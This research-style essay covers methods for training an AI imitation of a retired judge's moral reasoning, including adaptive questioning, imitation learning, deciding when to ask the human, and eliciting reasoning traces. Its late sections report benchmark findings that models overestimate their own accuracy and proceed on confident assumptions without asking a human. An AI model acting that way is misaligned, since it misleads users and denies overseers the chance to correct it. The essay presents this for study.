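Adaptive choice did much better when Wang, Wu and Zeevi replaced the real respondents with simulated ones whose answers came from the personas. It beat the random and fixed methods at every number of questions until the questions ran out. After 20 questions it scored 1.043, while the other two both scored 1.074. The real respondents were harder because none was exactly like any persona.

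Honest answers can make a wrong model worse. Suppose the trainers have two models of the judge. In one, she keeps secrets to protect the client, and in the other, she keeps them to protect public trust in lawyers. On every question where the models disagree, each gives 90% probability to its own answer and 10% to the other's. But the judge actually decides by whether disclosure would hurt anyone still alive, and her answers on those questions happen to match the public-trust model six times out of ten.

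The trainers start with equal weights, so their combined prediction on these questions is 50% and their log loss is 1 bit. They then ask ten of the questions. Each match multiplies the odds in favour of the public-trust model by nine, and each mismatch divides them by nine. After six matches and four mismatches, the odds are 81 to 1. The combined prediction gives the public-trust answer a probability of 89%, although she would give that answer only 60% of the time. The loss on further questions of this kind rises to 1.38 bits.

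Random questions could cause this too, but adaptive choice makes it harder to recover. Once nearly all the weight is on public trust, the highest-scoring questions will separate different versions of that idea, such as whether the judge cares about trust in lawyers or in courts. Questions about living relatives will score poorly if all those versions predict the same answers. A fixed list would include some questions about relatives whatever she had said earlier. Wang, Wu and Zeevi give the same explanation for why the fixed set overtook the adaptive method.

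They also showed that overconfidence can make predictions worse as more questions are asked. In one test, they gave each persona a single favourite answer to each question, with only a small probability of any other. With adaptive questions, log loss rose from 1.218 after five questions to 1.399 after 20, which is worse than treating all four options as equally likely. With the original, more spread-out probabilities, it fell from 1.003 to 0.984 on a sample of the same size.

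Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain why active learning, the general name for letting a model choose its own training examples, is especially vulnerable to a wrong model. The model does damage twice, because the trainers use it both to choose the questions and to interpret the answers. Let $f^*$ be the person's true answers, $\bar f$ the best model of the kind the trainers are using, and $\hat f$ the model they end up with. The average squared error on the questions that matter is then

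$$E[(\hat f - f^*)^2] = E[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + E[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2E[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)]$$

The first term is the error of even the best model of that kind, and no choice of questions can reduce it. The second comes from having too few answers, or unhelpful ones. The third depends on whether the two errors are in the same direction. Suppose the best available model rates a disclosure 10 points too high on a 100-point scale. The squared error is 225 if the chosen questions raise the rating by 5 points, and 25 if they lower it by 5.

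Information gain doesn't account for the third term or for whether the chosen questions resemble those the model will later face. Tang and colleagues designed a selection rule that accounts for both. In their experiments, it beat rules that chose questions by informativeness alone, representativeness alone, or a combination of the two.

### Shifting and complicated moral views

Moral views may fit the usual assumptions of active learning especially badly. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) lists three of these assumptions: the person's views are stable, the model can represent them, and the answers contain little noise. Psychologists have found reasons to doubt all three for moral judgements, so Keswani and colleagues simulated what happens when each one fails.

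Keswani and colleagues simulated people choosing between pairs of cases, such as two patients who both need the one available kidney. Most of these simulated people gave a weight to each feature of a case, such as a patient's age or number of dependants, and chose the case with the higher weighted total. After 5 to 50 comparisons, the program had to predict the person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons. The researchers compared random questions with two adaptive methods. BALD chooses questions by information gain, and the other method picks the comparison closest to a tie under the current model.

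To test unstable views, they changed each person's weights after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Some people narrowed their attention to a single feature, some went from considering one feature to considering all of them, and some switched to unrelated weights. Before the change, both adaptive methods did better than random questions. With five features, BALD often regained its lead, and after a switch to unrelated weights it did so within 20 comparisons on average. With ten features, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they had chosen their questions using answers that no longer reflected the person's views.

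In the second set of simulations, the program assumed a weighted total but the person decided in some other way. Some people followed a few if-then rules, some let one feature change the importance of another, and some used information that the program did not have. Adaptive methods kept their advantage only when the mismatch was small. For people who followed if-then rules about cases with few features, adaptive methods did about as well as random questions or worse. A lawyer's thinking about confidentiality contains many if-then rules, so a simple weighted model of it would be a poor basis for choosing questions. A language model can represent such rules, but it may still start with the wrong ones.

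The effect of noise depended on where it came from. If it entered after the person had weighed the two cases, it mostly changed close decisions, and BALD beat random questions even when there was a lot of noise. If the person's weights varied from one question to the next, adaptive methods had almost no advantage unless the variation was small. An example of the first kind would be the judge wavering about the bus driver because his case is close. She might also care more about public safety on some days than on others, which would be closer to the second kind.

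These simulations show what can go wrong, but not how often it does with real people. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, had already tested chosen questions on real people, using the moral question of how hospitals should ration critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. They had 193 online workers after checks for careless answers. Participants compared pairs of policies, each described by the life-years it would save, the overall survival rate, and each age group's chances of getting a bed and of surviving. Every participant answered ten comparisons chosen adaptively and ten chosen at random, with brain-teasers in between, and about half got the random ones first.

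The program then recommended one policy based on each set of ten answers, and participants chose between the two recommendations. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on adaptive questions and 61 the one based on random questions. A split that uneven would be unlikely by chance. The program chose each adaptive question to improve its eventual recommendation as much as possible in the worst case that still fitted the person's answers, rather than to maximize information gain.

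This is good evidence that targeting can work on a moral question, but the conditions were favourable. Participants took six and a half minutes on average to finish the questionnaire, so their views had little time to shift. They compared lists of numbers, which are much easier to score with a weighted total than a story about a dead client's letters. The final choice tested whether people liked a recommendation, and it is easier to recommend something people like than to predict what they would say about a new case.

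### Relevant questions and unusual answers

Targeting brings large gains when most of the available questions are irrelevant. Gui and colleagues compared ways of choosing 20 questions from their psychiatric question bank to establish ten yes-or-no facts about a simulated patient. Random questions recovered 51.7% of the facts, a fixed sequence based on clinical guidelines recovered 84.8%, and questions chosen adaptively by GPT-4o recovered 95.4%. Switching from random questions to the fixed sequence therefore produced about three quarters of the total improvement.

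Adaptive choice mattered more with patients who were guarded and gave short answers. With them, random questions recovered 26.5% of the facts, the fixed sequence 59.5% and adaptive choice 89.0%. The fixed sequence moved on after one question per topic, while GPT-4o could follow up when a patient avoided the subject. But there were only four simulated patients, and GPT-4o had a list of the facts still missing. The judge's trainers would have no such list, since they don't know in advance which distinctions she will make.

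Chosen questions may help most with people who hold unusual opinions. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, fine-tuned a language model on many people's answers to political polls and, separately, on students' answers to mathematics questions. For each new person, the program chose questions from a pool of 20 and predicted the answers to five others. Choosing by information gain always beat random choice, and its advantage was largest when fewer than 30% of the population shared the person's answer. Planning several questions ahead improved the results further.

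This result is encouraging because the judge's most valuable answers are probably those that most people would not give. However, the model had learned which answers tend to go together from many people who had answered the same kinds of question. A project studying a handful of wise people won't have such data unless it first gives them all a long common questionnaire, and even then the sample would be small.

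An easier way to choose questions is to ask those on which people in general differ most. *Synthetic Personalities* tested this with a German household survey. The researchers ranked 728 questions by the entropy of the whole population's answers, then built twins of 500 people from their answers to the top quarter of the questions, the top half and so on. Random sets of the same size worked just as well, with no statistically detectable difference at any size. Twins improved as they got more answers.

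The ranking was the same for everyone, regardless of what they had already said or which answers the twins would have to predict. The result is therefore a reason not to choose the judge's questions by how controversial they are, but it does not show whether choosing them by information gain would have worked better. The researchers suggest relevance to the target question as an alternative but did not test it.

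*Forty Questions* (2026) gives a clearer example of chosen questions beating random ones, though its subjects were language models. The task was to identify which of a known group of models had produced a set of one-word answers. Ten selected questions identified the right model 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. With 25 questions, the figures were closer, at 97.1% and 92.7%. When the researchers repeated the selection on the other half of the data, only four of the first ten questions were the same, because many questions carried similar information. If many lists would work about as well for the judge, trainers should probably not spend long looking for the best one.

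### Older warnings about active learning

Researchers reported problems with active learning before anyone used it to build digital twins. Keswani and colleagues cite two examples. Lowell and colleagues argued in 2019 that data collected through active learning can depend too closely on the model that selected it and generalise badly. In a 2021 study of systems that answer questions about images, Karamcheti and colleagues found that outliers can stop active learning from beating random selection.

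The first problem could easily affect a long project, because the judge's answers should remain useful for years but the trainers will probably want to replace their base model much sooner. If the old model chose every question, the new one will be trained on answers aimed at the old model's weak points. Outliers could be a problem if the candidate list includes very strange cases that all the models disagree on but no user would ever ask about.

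More recent work suggests that selection helps less when the base model is powerful. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to seven billion weights on AI raters' preferences between pairs of answers. Their active method first picked the prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs of answers whose estimated scores differed most. It did little or no better than random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that these models have already learned so much that a varied random sample is enough to steer them.

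They found one exception. When they trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to be harmless, random selection sometimes badly damaged its general abilities. Its average score on standard tests fell by about 10 or 12 points, depending on the rater, but hardly changed with active selection. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

This study concerns training on ratings, and its method relied partly on entropy, so it is only indirect evidence about imitation and information gain. The extra computing time would also matter less to a project limited mainly by the judge's time. But the study is a reason not to assume that choosing uncertain cases must be better than choosing at random.

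Statisticians are still looking for ways to choose questions safely when the model is wrong. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes how the program updates its probabilities, both when it chooses a question and when it interprets the answer, so that an inaccurate model is less misleading. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) calls earlier fixes of this kind ad hoc and looks for the choice that does best in the worst case.

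### How to divide the judge's questions

A project can get some of the benefit of targeting without relying on it completely. The judge's trainers might divide her 200 questions like this:

- 40 random questions, held out for the final test.
- 80 questions from a fixed, expert-written list that covers the topics users will ask about.
- 40 random questions for training.
- 40 questions chosen by information gain about a set of target questions.

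The exact numbers are a judgement call. The fixed list should come first, because adaptive choice needs a reasonable initial model of the judge. Both sets of random questions should cover the kinds of case that users will bring, in the same proportions, because a random draw from questions written by a language model could leave out common problems.

Random training questions also limit how unrepresentative the training data can become. Tang and colleagues derive an upper limit on a model's error that grows with the largest ratio between a kind of question's share of use and its share of training. If a quarter of the training questions are a representative random sample, that ratio should be at most about four, whatever the other questions are. Trainers can then give extra weight to answers on topics they asked about too rarely.

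The random training questions can also reveal a wrong model before it does much harm. The trainers should record the models' combined prediction before the judge answers each one. An average log loss well above the average entropy of those predictions suggests that the models are wrong. In the example with the two wrong models, the entropy after ten questions was 0.50 bits but the loss was 1.38. If the trainers see a gap like that, they should stop choosing targeted questions and write new descriptions of how the judge might think.

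If she changes her mind during the project, they can give her recent answers more weight, as Keswani and colleagues suggest, or discard the early ones. But they first have to notice the change, which is another reason to repeat some questions.

They should also compare methods by the hour, not only by the question. Uncertain cases are often difficult, and the judge may need 12 minutes for one instead of six. Five targeted questions would then take as long as ten random ones. In Wang, Wu and Zeevi's survey, five adaptive questions were worth about 12 random ones, so at that rate targeting would still be slightly better at the start, but it could easily become worse later.

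The trainers could test targeting by training two adapters, one on the fixed list plus the 40 random answers and the other on the fixed list plus the 40 targeted ones. One subject would not be enough, because a 40-question test would measure the difference in accuracy only to within about 14 percentage points if exactly one adapter is right on a fifth of the held-out questions. Ten subjects with 40 test questions each would reduce that to about four points. Leong's plan already calls for a separate model of each wise person, so a project that followed it could make this comparison without extra interviews.

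## Asking the person again while the model is in use

The methods described so far collect the judge's answers before anyone uses the model that imitates her. Once people are conversing with the model, their messages will depend partly on its earlier replies. Suppose a nurse asks about a patient who is hiding an infection from his wife. The judge would advise the nurse to press the patient to tell his wife himself. The model instead advises the nurse to tell the wife, and in her next message the nurse reports that she has done so and that the patient is threatening to sue.

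The judge has never discussed what to do at that point, because she would not have led anyone there, so the model has no example of her in that position. Models predict people less well in unfamiliar circumstances, which makes a second mistake more likely than the first.

### How mistakes multiply

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the standard analysis of this problem. Let $T$ be the number of turns in a conversation and $e$ the chance, per turn, that the model departs from what the judge would say, measured on conversations that she conducts herself. The first departure can come at any of the $T$ turns and may spoil every turn after it. The expected number of extra mistakes is therefore at most

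$$T \times T \times e = T^2 e$$

In some problems the mistakes do grow with the square of the length $T$. If $e$ is instead the error rate on conversations that the model conducts, the limit falls to $uTe$, where $u$ is the total loss from one mistake if the judge took over straight afterwards. If she could put things right at once, $u$ would be about 1. If the mistake were beyond repair, $u$ could be as large as $T$, and the advantage would disappear.

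With an error rate of 2%, the expected numbers of mistakes are:

| | 20 turns | 40 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes never lead to others | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Every turn after the first mistake is wrong | 3.7 | 12.8 |
| Upper limit for plain copying, $T^2e$ | 8 | 32 |
| Upper limit $uTe$, with $u = 2$ | 0.8 | 1.6 |

To get the lower limit, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. For the judge, the loop would run as follows:

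1. Train a model on the answers she has already given.
2. Let the model hold conversations. In early rounds she can supply some of the replies herself, so that a weak model doesn't wander into situations that a better one would never reach.
3. Show her each point at which a reply was due, and ask what she would have said there.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new model on everything and go back to step 2.
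6. After the last round, keep whichever model does best on held-out conversations.

The 2% in the table makes DAgger look slightly better than it is. DAgger's error rate is that of the best single model across the conversations from every round, which may be higher than 2% because that model has to handle more kinds of situation. The guarantee also adds a constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

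DAgger helps language models that work over many turns. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to fix software, with a larger model as the teacher. With DAgger, their 8-billion-parameter model solved 29.8% of a standard set of problems, compared with 23.4% after plain fine-tuning and 26.2% after the best alternative. They also measured how far a 4-billion-parameter student's predictions differed from the teacher's in situations the student's own actions had led to. Under plain fine-tuning, the gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.13 as training went on, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

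But their teacher was a program that could label every turn of thousands of runs. At six minutes a reply, labelling one 20-turn conversation would take the judge two hours. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a variant that might suit her better, in which the expert takes over from a random point in the student's run. She would read half a conversation once and then write several replies.

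### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the case for live questions is weaker than the squared term suggests. The older analysis takes the error rate per turn as given, whereas they analyzed the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a conversation. Up to the first departure, the model and the expert are in the same situation, so this chance is the same whichever of them conducts the conversation. Training on the expert's own conversations can therefore limit this chance directly.

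They studied training with log loss, which is what ordinary fine-tuning uses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's shortfall in total score is at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2M/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of complete conversations by the expert, $M$ is the number of candidate models, and $R$ is the range of possible scores for a whole conversation. If users care only about the final advice, $R$ is 1 and length drops out altogether. If every turn counts, $R$ equals $T$ and the shortfall grows in proportion to length, not its square.

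This result requires that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly and that the expert always gives the same reply in the same situation. The number of candidates must also not grow rapidly with the length of the task, which is a reasonable assumption for language models because they use the same weights at every turn. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues proved that no method of live questioning can do better in general. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 steps to 500 did not make copying noticeably worse. Copying did get worse with length on a task about closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences required a more complex expert.

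The judge meets these conditions poorly. She wavers, and for experts who waver the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which live questions don't improve in general. Also, $n$ in the theorem is the number of whole conversations, but her interviews consist of separate answers. With a million candidate models, $R = 1$ and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a shortfall below a tenth of the range would take 1,400 conversations, and she could complete only ten in twenty hours.

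No candidate will match the judge exactly, either. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that without an exact match, errors can again grow with length, even if a good candidate exists. This limit applies to every training method that adds up losses step by step, including those that live imitation uses. Asking the judge more questions would give the trainers better data but would not remove the limit.

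The best argument for live questions is based on the cost of each answer. Foster and colleagues counted whole conversations, while *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts single answers. Its method runs the current model, asks the expert about one random moment from the run, and updates the model. The method's guarantee is better than that of plain copying if a live answer costs less than about $R/u$ times as much as one turn of an ordinary recorded conversation. With 20 turns that all count and $u = 2$, a live answer could cost up to ten times as much as a recorded turn.

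On several simulated robot tasks, the method matched or beat copying while using half as many answers. Li and Zhang also proved that starting from existing recordings and then asking live questions is never much worse than using either alone. Their proofs still assume that the expert is consistent and that one of the candidates matches the expert. Even so, this order suits the judge well, because she could give her 200 interview answers first and then comment on single moments from real conversations.

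### Asking when plausible models disagree

DAgger collects answers for the next round of training, but someone may need the judge's help in the middle of a conversation. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that decides at every step whether to act or to ask the person it imitates. Earlier theory assumed that the learner can start afresh after a bad run. Their imitator can't, which makes its situation like that of a nurse who has already told the wife.

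The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator (here, the judge) and a weight for each. It then repeats these steps:

1. Update the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the answers that the judge herself gave.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model on the shortlist if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
3. For each possible answer, take the lowest probability that any shortlisted model assigns to it.
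4. Give each answer with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over, ask the judge.

The three equally likely models that disagreed about telling a dead client's secret to his daughter gave "yes" probabilities of 90%, 90% and 10%. The lowest probability from any model is 10% for "yes" and 10% for "no", so the imitator asks the judge the remaining 80% of the time. On the bus driver question, all three models gave "yes" a probability of 50%, so the imitator never asks and answers at random, as the judge would.

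Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the judge says no to the daughter and to two similar requests. The first two models then drop off the shortlist, and only the third is used to answer such requests. A smaller $\alpha$ would keep the first two on the list longer, and the judge would have to answer more questions.

Cohen and colleagues proved that the questions become rarer. If $q_t$ is the chance of asking at step $t$, $A$ the number of possible answers and $w$ the starting weight of the true model, then

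$$E\left[\sum_t q_t^3\right] \le A\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The total is finite, so the chance of asking shrinks towards zero, although the questions may never stop. The true model also stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$.

As long as the correct model of the judge is among those being considered, the imitator by itself never chooses an answer more often than she would, because it always uses the lowest estimate. Bad outcomes become more likely only because she also chooses when the imitator asks her. If the third model is right, she would say yes to the daughter 10% of the time. The imitator says yes 10% of the time by itself, and she says yes in a tenth of the 80% of cases that reach her, which adds 8% for a total of 18%. At any one step, the probability of an answer can rise by a factor of at most $1 + q_t$. Over ten steps like this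 one, the factor could reach about 350, so the guarantee depends on the questions eventually becoming rare.

The general theorem is that an event that is unlikely enough with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. Both bounds are much too loose to plan with. With two possible answers, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the first bound would allow the imitator to ask at each of the first 4.8 trillion steps. The bound on the probability of a bad event would fall below 100% only if that event had a probability of less than one in $10^{7000}$ with the demonstrator in charge.

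A toy example in the paper is more encouraging. An imitator with about half a million candidate models recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps, it asked the demonstrator about 487 times, and no client quit.

The theorems also rest on strong assumptions. The true demonstrator must be among the models considered, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many settings. The programmers must set $\alpha$ well below the true model's starting weight without knowing that weight. The results on bad events require the world to react to an answer the same way whoever gave it, but a nurse might well follow advice more readily if she knew the judge had written it. Finally, the demonstrator must answer whenever asked.

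### Ten questions a week

If the judge agreed to answer ten questions a week after the interviews end, the 487 questions in the toy example would take her almost a year. An imitator that knew nothing about her would also ask most of them at the beginning, when she would be least able to keep up. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a run of consecutive answers from the demonstrator, which the interviews could provide. Raising $\alpha$ would also reduce the number of questions, but it would make the true model more likely to drop off the shortlist.

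A project with a budget needs a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the simplest one. If asking costs $c_a$ and a wrong answer costs $c_w$, the model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below

$$1 - \frac{c_a}{c_w}$$

If a mistake is ten times as bad as having to ask a question, the model should ask the person whenever it is less than 90% confident in its own answer. A model that overestimates its accuracy by eight percentage points will skip the question even when its accuracy is as low as 82%.

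That rule could easily produce 50 questions in a busy week. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the best rule for a fixed budget, which is to rank cases by how much the expert's input should reduce the expected loss and ask about the top share. If the model gives 500 replies a week, the judge should see the top 2%. Expected loss depends on the stakes as well as the chance of error, so a 5% chance of exposing someone to violence deserves more of her time than a 40% chance of misjudging the tone of a letter. The trainers can't see the week's cases in advance, so they would have to set the cut-off from earlier weeks and save a few questions for Friday.

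Language models do not follow such rules reliably without training. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its cases. The estimates ranged from 53% to more than 90% and differed widely even between models from the same company. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

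Models can also ask for help too often. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports that models consulted an expert even when the stated penalty for doing so guaranteed a lower score.

The rule is easy to teach. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned a small model on worked examples of the cost calculation, and it then chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of decision it had not trained on. But the prompt included the likely accuracy of the model's prediction. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which derives a similar threshold for handing work to a stronger model, also finds that success depends on well-calibrated estimates. The judge's trainers would do better to calculate the uncertainty outside the model, from the disagreement between several adapters,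 and use a fixed rule to decide what she sees.

### What to tell the user in the meantime

The user may have to wait days for the judge's answer. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a prototype digital twin that returns nothing when there is too little evidence about the person. That is honest but doesn't help the nurse much. The model could explain that it can't tell what the judge would say, describe the two positions it can't decide between, and say when an answer should come.

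The model could also recommend a step that the nurse can reverse, such as speaking to the patient again before telling anyone else. This would keep $u$ small, because the judge could still put things right when she replied, and a small $u$ makes live questions worthwhile.

Sometimes there is no reversible step. If the bus driver is due at work tomorrow morning, waiting for the judge amounts to deciding to keep his secret. The project should decide in advance which cases go to someone who can respond at once, such as a hospital's on-call ethics adviser, even though the answer won't be the judge's.

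The model should not present its guess as the judge's own reply. *From Role to Person* (2026) argues that a stand-in for an absent person should never impersonate them or commit to actions on their behalf. Users also need to know beforehand that the judge may read what they write, since someone who asks whether to break a confidence usually reveals it in the question.

### Confident mistakes

No threshold catches a mistake the model is confident about. If the shortlisted models all make the same wrong prediction, their lowest probabilities add up to 1, so Cohen and colleagues' imitator will never query the judge. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies models that share a queue of human experts, and in its set-up an answer sent out without review yields no feedback on whether it was right. A project that sends the judge only uncertain cases will therefore not find out whether the model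 was right in the others.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how often this happens when information is missing. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks and gave the models a tool for asking a simulated human. With all the facts, the four models solved 86–91% of the database tasks. When they had to notice the gaps and ask, they solved 5–39%. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, asked about 61% of the missing facts, and GPT-5.3-Codex about 14%. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 37%. The models often filled a gap with a confident assumption and carried on. Newer models may do better, but the judge's imitation would have a harder task, since nothing in a nurse's question shows where the judge would disagree with the imitation.

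The trainers could reserve two of her ten weekly questions for replies picked at random, however confident the model was. She would see the conversation up to the model's reply, but not the reply itself, and say what she would have answered. If 5% of replies were confident mistakes, two checks a week would have a 64% chance of finding at least one within ten weeks, and would find about five in a year. Her answers would also be good training data, because Li and Zhang's method requires answers at random moments in the model's own conversations.

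Five a year is not many, so the project would also need triggers that don't depend on the model's confidence. Any case in which someone might be hurt could go to the judge automatically, and users could ask for her when a reply seemed wrong. Training the model to ask might also help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-weight model for asking relevant questions that covered the gaps, and it got better at asking and at finishing the tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on. They could calculate that reward because they had planted every gap themselves. The project would have to build its own list of gaps from the confident mistakes the judge had already caught.

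## Having people write out reasoning they would normally skip

When the judge corrects one of the model's replies, she may send back only a verdict. Suppose a man has inherited a gene that greatly raises his risk of bowel cancer, and he has forbidden his doctor to tell his sister, who may carry it too. The judge answers, "Give him a week to tell her himself, then the doctor should." The trainers know her view of this case but not which facts led her to it, so they can't tell whether she would say the same if the next patient had an inherited disease that nobody can treat.

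Leong would ask her for the missing steps, even on points so basic that she wouldn't normally reason through them. He calls this chain of thought data, after the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers also call such an account a reasoning trace. His plan assumes that people can report these steps, and that the steps they report are the ones that produced the answer. Psychologists have debated both assumptions for about half a century.

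### Why the obvious steps are missing

Writers leave out some steps because readers don't need them. A ruling on the man with the gene might never mention that he is an adult who understood what he was asking for, since any lawyer would take that for granted. A model can learn from other text that doctors normally respect an adult's wishes, but not how much the judge's ruling depended on it.

People leave out other steps because they no longer notice them. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that people can report what they are attending to, which is held briefly in short-term memory. As people practise a task, fewer intermediate results pass through that memory, until only the final one does. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which typically makes it run faster but makes its intermediate stages harder to inspect. Experts can also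 leave out what they recognise in a situation. Chess grandmasters, for example, often don't mention the feature of a position that led them straight to a move.

A third kind of knowledge never gets into documents because it looks too informal. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. This rule was valuable, but no official procedure would have included it. The judge may have similar rules. Perhaps she is suspicious whenever someone who stands to inherit asks for a secret to be revealed.

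### What a model could learn from a trace

Here is the judge's answer about the sister in two forms, as training examples. The labels work like the "serious discussion" label Leong suggests.

| | Answer only | Answer with trace |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | The case, labelled "verdict" | The case, labelled "think first" |
| What the model learns to produce | Give him a week to tell her himself, then the doctor should. | He's an adult and he understood what he was asking for, so the promise counts. The sister isn't the patient. What does she lose? A scan could catch it early, so she loses a lot. If there were no treatment I'd stop there and keep quiet. Can she find out some other way? Not unless somebody tells her to look. How soon? Years, not days. So there's time for him to do it, with the doctor's help. Then the doctor says there's a risk in the family. Not his results, though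 she'll guess. *Verdict:* Give him a week to tell her himself, then the doctor should. |

In the first form, the model has to get from the case to the verdict without writing anything down, while in the second it can read the steps it has already written before it produces the next. The trace also shows that the judge would keep quiet about an untreatable disease, which the trainers couldn't learn from the verdict alone. Without the trace, they would have had to think of another question and ask her.

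Traces may be most valuable for revealing considerations the trainers hadn't thought of. Choosing questions by information gain only helps them decide among descriptions of the judge they already have. In the earlier example, both models were wrong, and ten more verdicts only made the trainers surer of one of them. A remark from the judge about living relatives could have shown them what both models lacked.

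Using traces complicates training a little. This one has about eight times as many words as the verdict, and ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so most of the training would go into how the judge talks while she thinks. The trainers can give the verdict extra weight, or include each case in both forms. Scoring takes more work as well. If $x$ is the case, $z$ a trace and $y$ a verdict, the model's probability for the verdict is an average over all the traces it might write:

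$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

In practice, the trainers would have the model write 50 traces or so and count the verdicts.

### Thinking aloud and explaining

The way trainers ask for a trace affects what they get. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), Ericsson and Simon recommend having people think aloud, saying whatever comes to mind while they concentrate on the task, without describing or explaining their thoughts to anyone. People, especially students, tend to start explaining, so Ericsson and Simon advise giving them simple warm-up tasks first, such as multiplying 24 by 36 in their heads.

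Someone who has understood the instruction will say things like "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four" and "seven twenty". The first three come from multiplying 36 by 4, and the last from multiplying it by 20. These words record the intermediate results in the order the person reached them, though they would be useless as an explanation. The judge's trace about the sister is similar in some ways. She asks herself questions, answers in fragments and leaves some thoughts unfinished.

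When people explain their thinking to a listener, they have to spell out their thoughts, make clear what they are referring to and check that they are making sense. Ericsson and Simon argue that this pushes people towards more orderly and rigorous strategies, which are easier to communicate. People's performance often changes when they explain their thinking, usually for the better. But studies have not found that merely thinking aloud changes the sequence of people's thoughts. Ericsson and Simon base this conclusion on more than 30 studies, though their main examples of expert thinking, such as chess and medical diagnosis, are tasks with better and worse answers that researchers can check. A moral judgement that starts with a feeling of unease may be harder to think through aloud without altering it.

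Trainers therefore have to choose between the judge's usual thinking and her best thinking. If they ask her to write out her reasons, as Leong's proposal seems to suggest, they will probably get something closer to her best. Many scientists think writing is the most effective way to develop their ideas, partly because they can criticise a thought once it is on paper. Ericsson and Simon also cite a creativity experiment in which people who wrote down their ideas evaluated and censored them more than people who spoke. A written explanation might be a better model for an adviser to follow, but it would be a worse record of how she decides. A project could collect both, as long as it labels them differently and doesn't mix them up in training.

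A more serious difficulty with Leong's request is that the basic steps he wants are the ones a practised person is least likely to notice taking. If the judge never attends to the fact that the patient is an adult, she can't remember having considered it. She can only infer that she must have, which makes her account a theory about herself. Trainers will probably learn more from her thoughts about a case that troubles her than from a detailed account of an easy one. Ericsson and Simon report that experts who think aloud do put planning, evaluation and reasoning into words, and that this thinking contributes to their superior performance.

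Interviewers can change details of a case to find the easy steps a person leaves out of her written reasoning. If she answers differently when the patient is fifteen, his age mattered to her answer, whether or not she had noticed it.

### Interviewing for the missing steps

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for finding out what skilled people know and how they use it. Hoffman sets out one of the shorter versions, the recent case walkthrough, along with advice on preparation and analysis. Adapted to the judge, it would go roughly like this:

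1. Read her rulings and essays first. Hoffman interviewed people who interpret aerial photographs, and saw no sense in using an expert's time to ask what limestone is. Nobody should use the judge's time to ask what legal privilege is.
2. Give her a case and let her think aloud until she reaches a verdict, without interrupting.
3. Straight afterwards, have her go back over what she did, step by step, and write the steps down in order.
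4. Read the list back to her and ask for corrections and additions.
5. Go through the corrected list one step at a time with set questions. What information did she need here? Where did she get it? How did this case compare with typical ones? Did she rely on any guidance, and how did she know she could trust it?
6. Have two people independently sort the statements in the transcript into categories, such as facts, goals and rules. Researchers usually look for agreement of at least 85%, and frequent disagreement may mean that the categories need work.

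Hoffman's version starts from the most recent problem the person handled at work. The judge is retired, so her last real case may be years old, and a case she has just decided in front of the interviewer is a better starting point.

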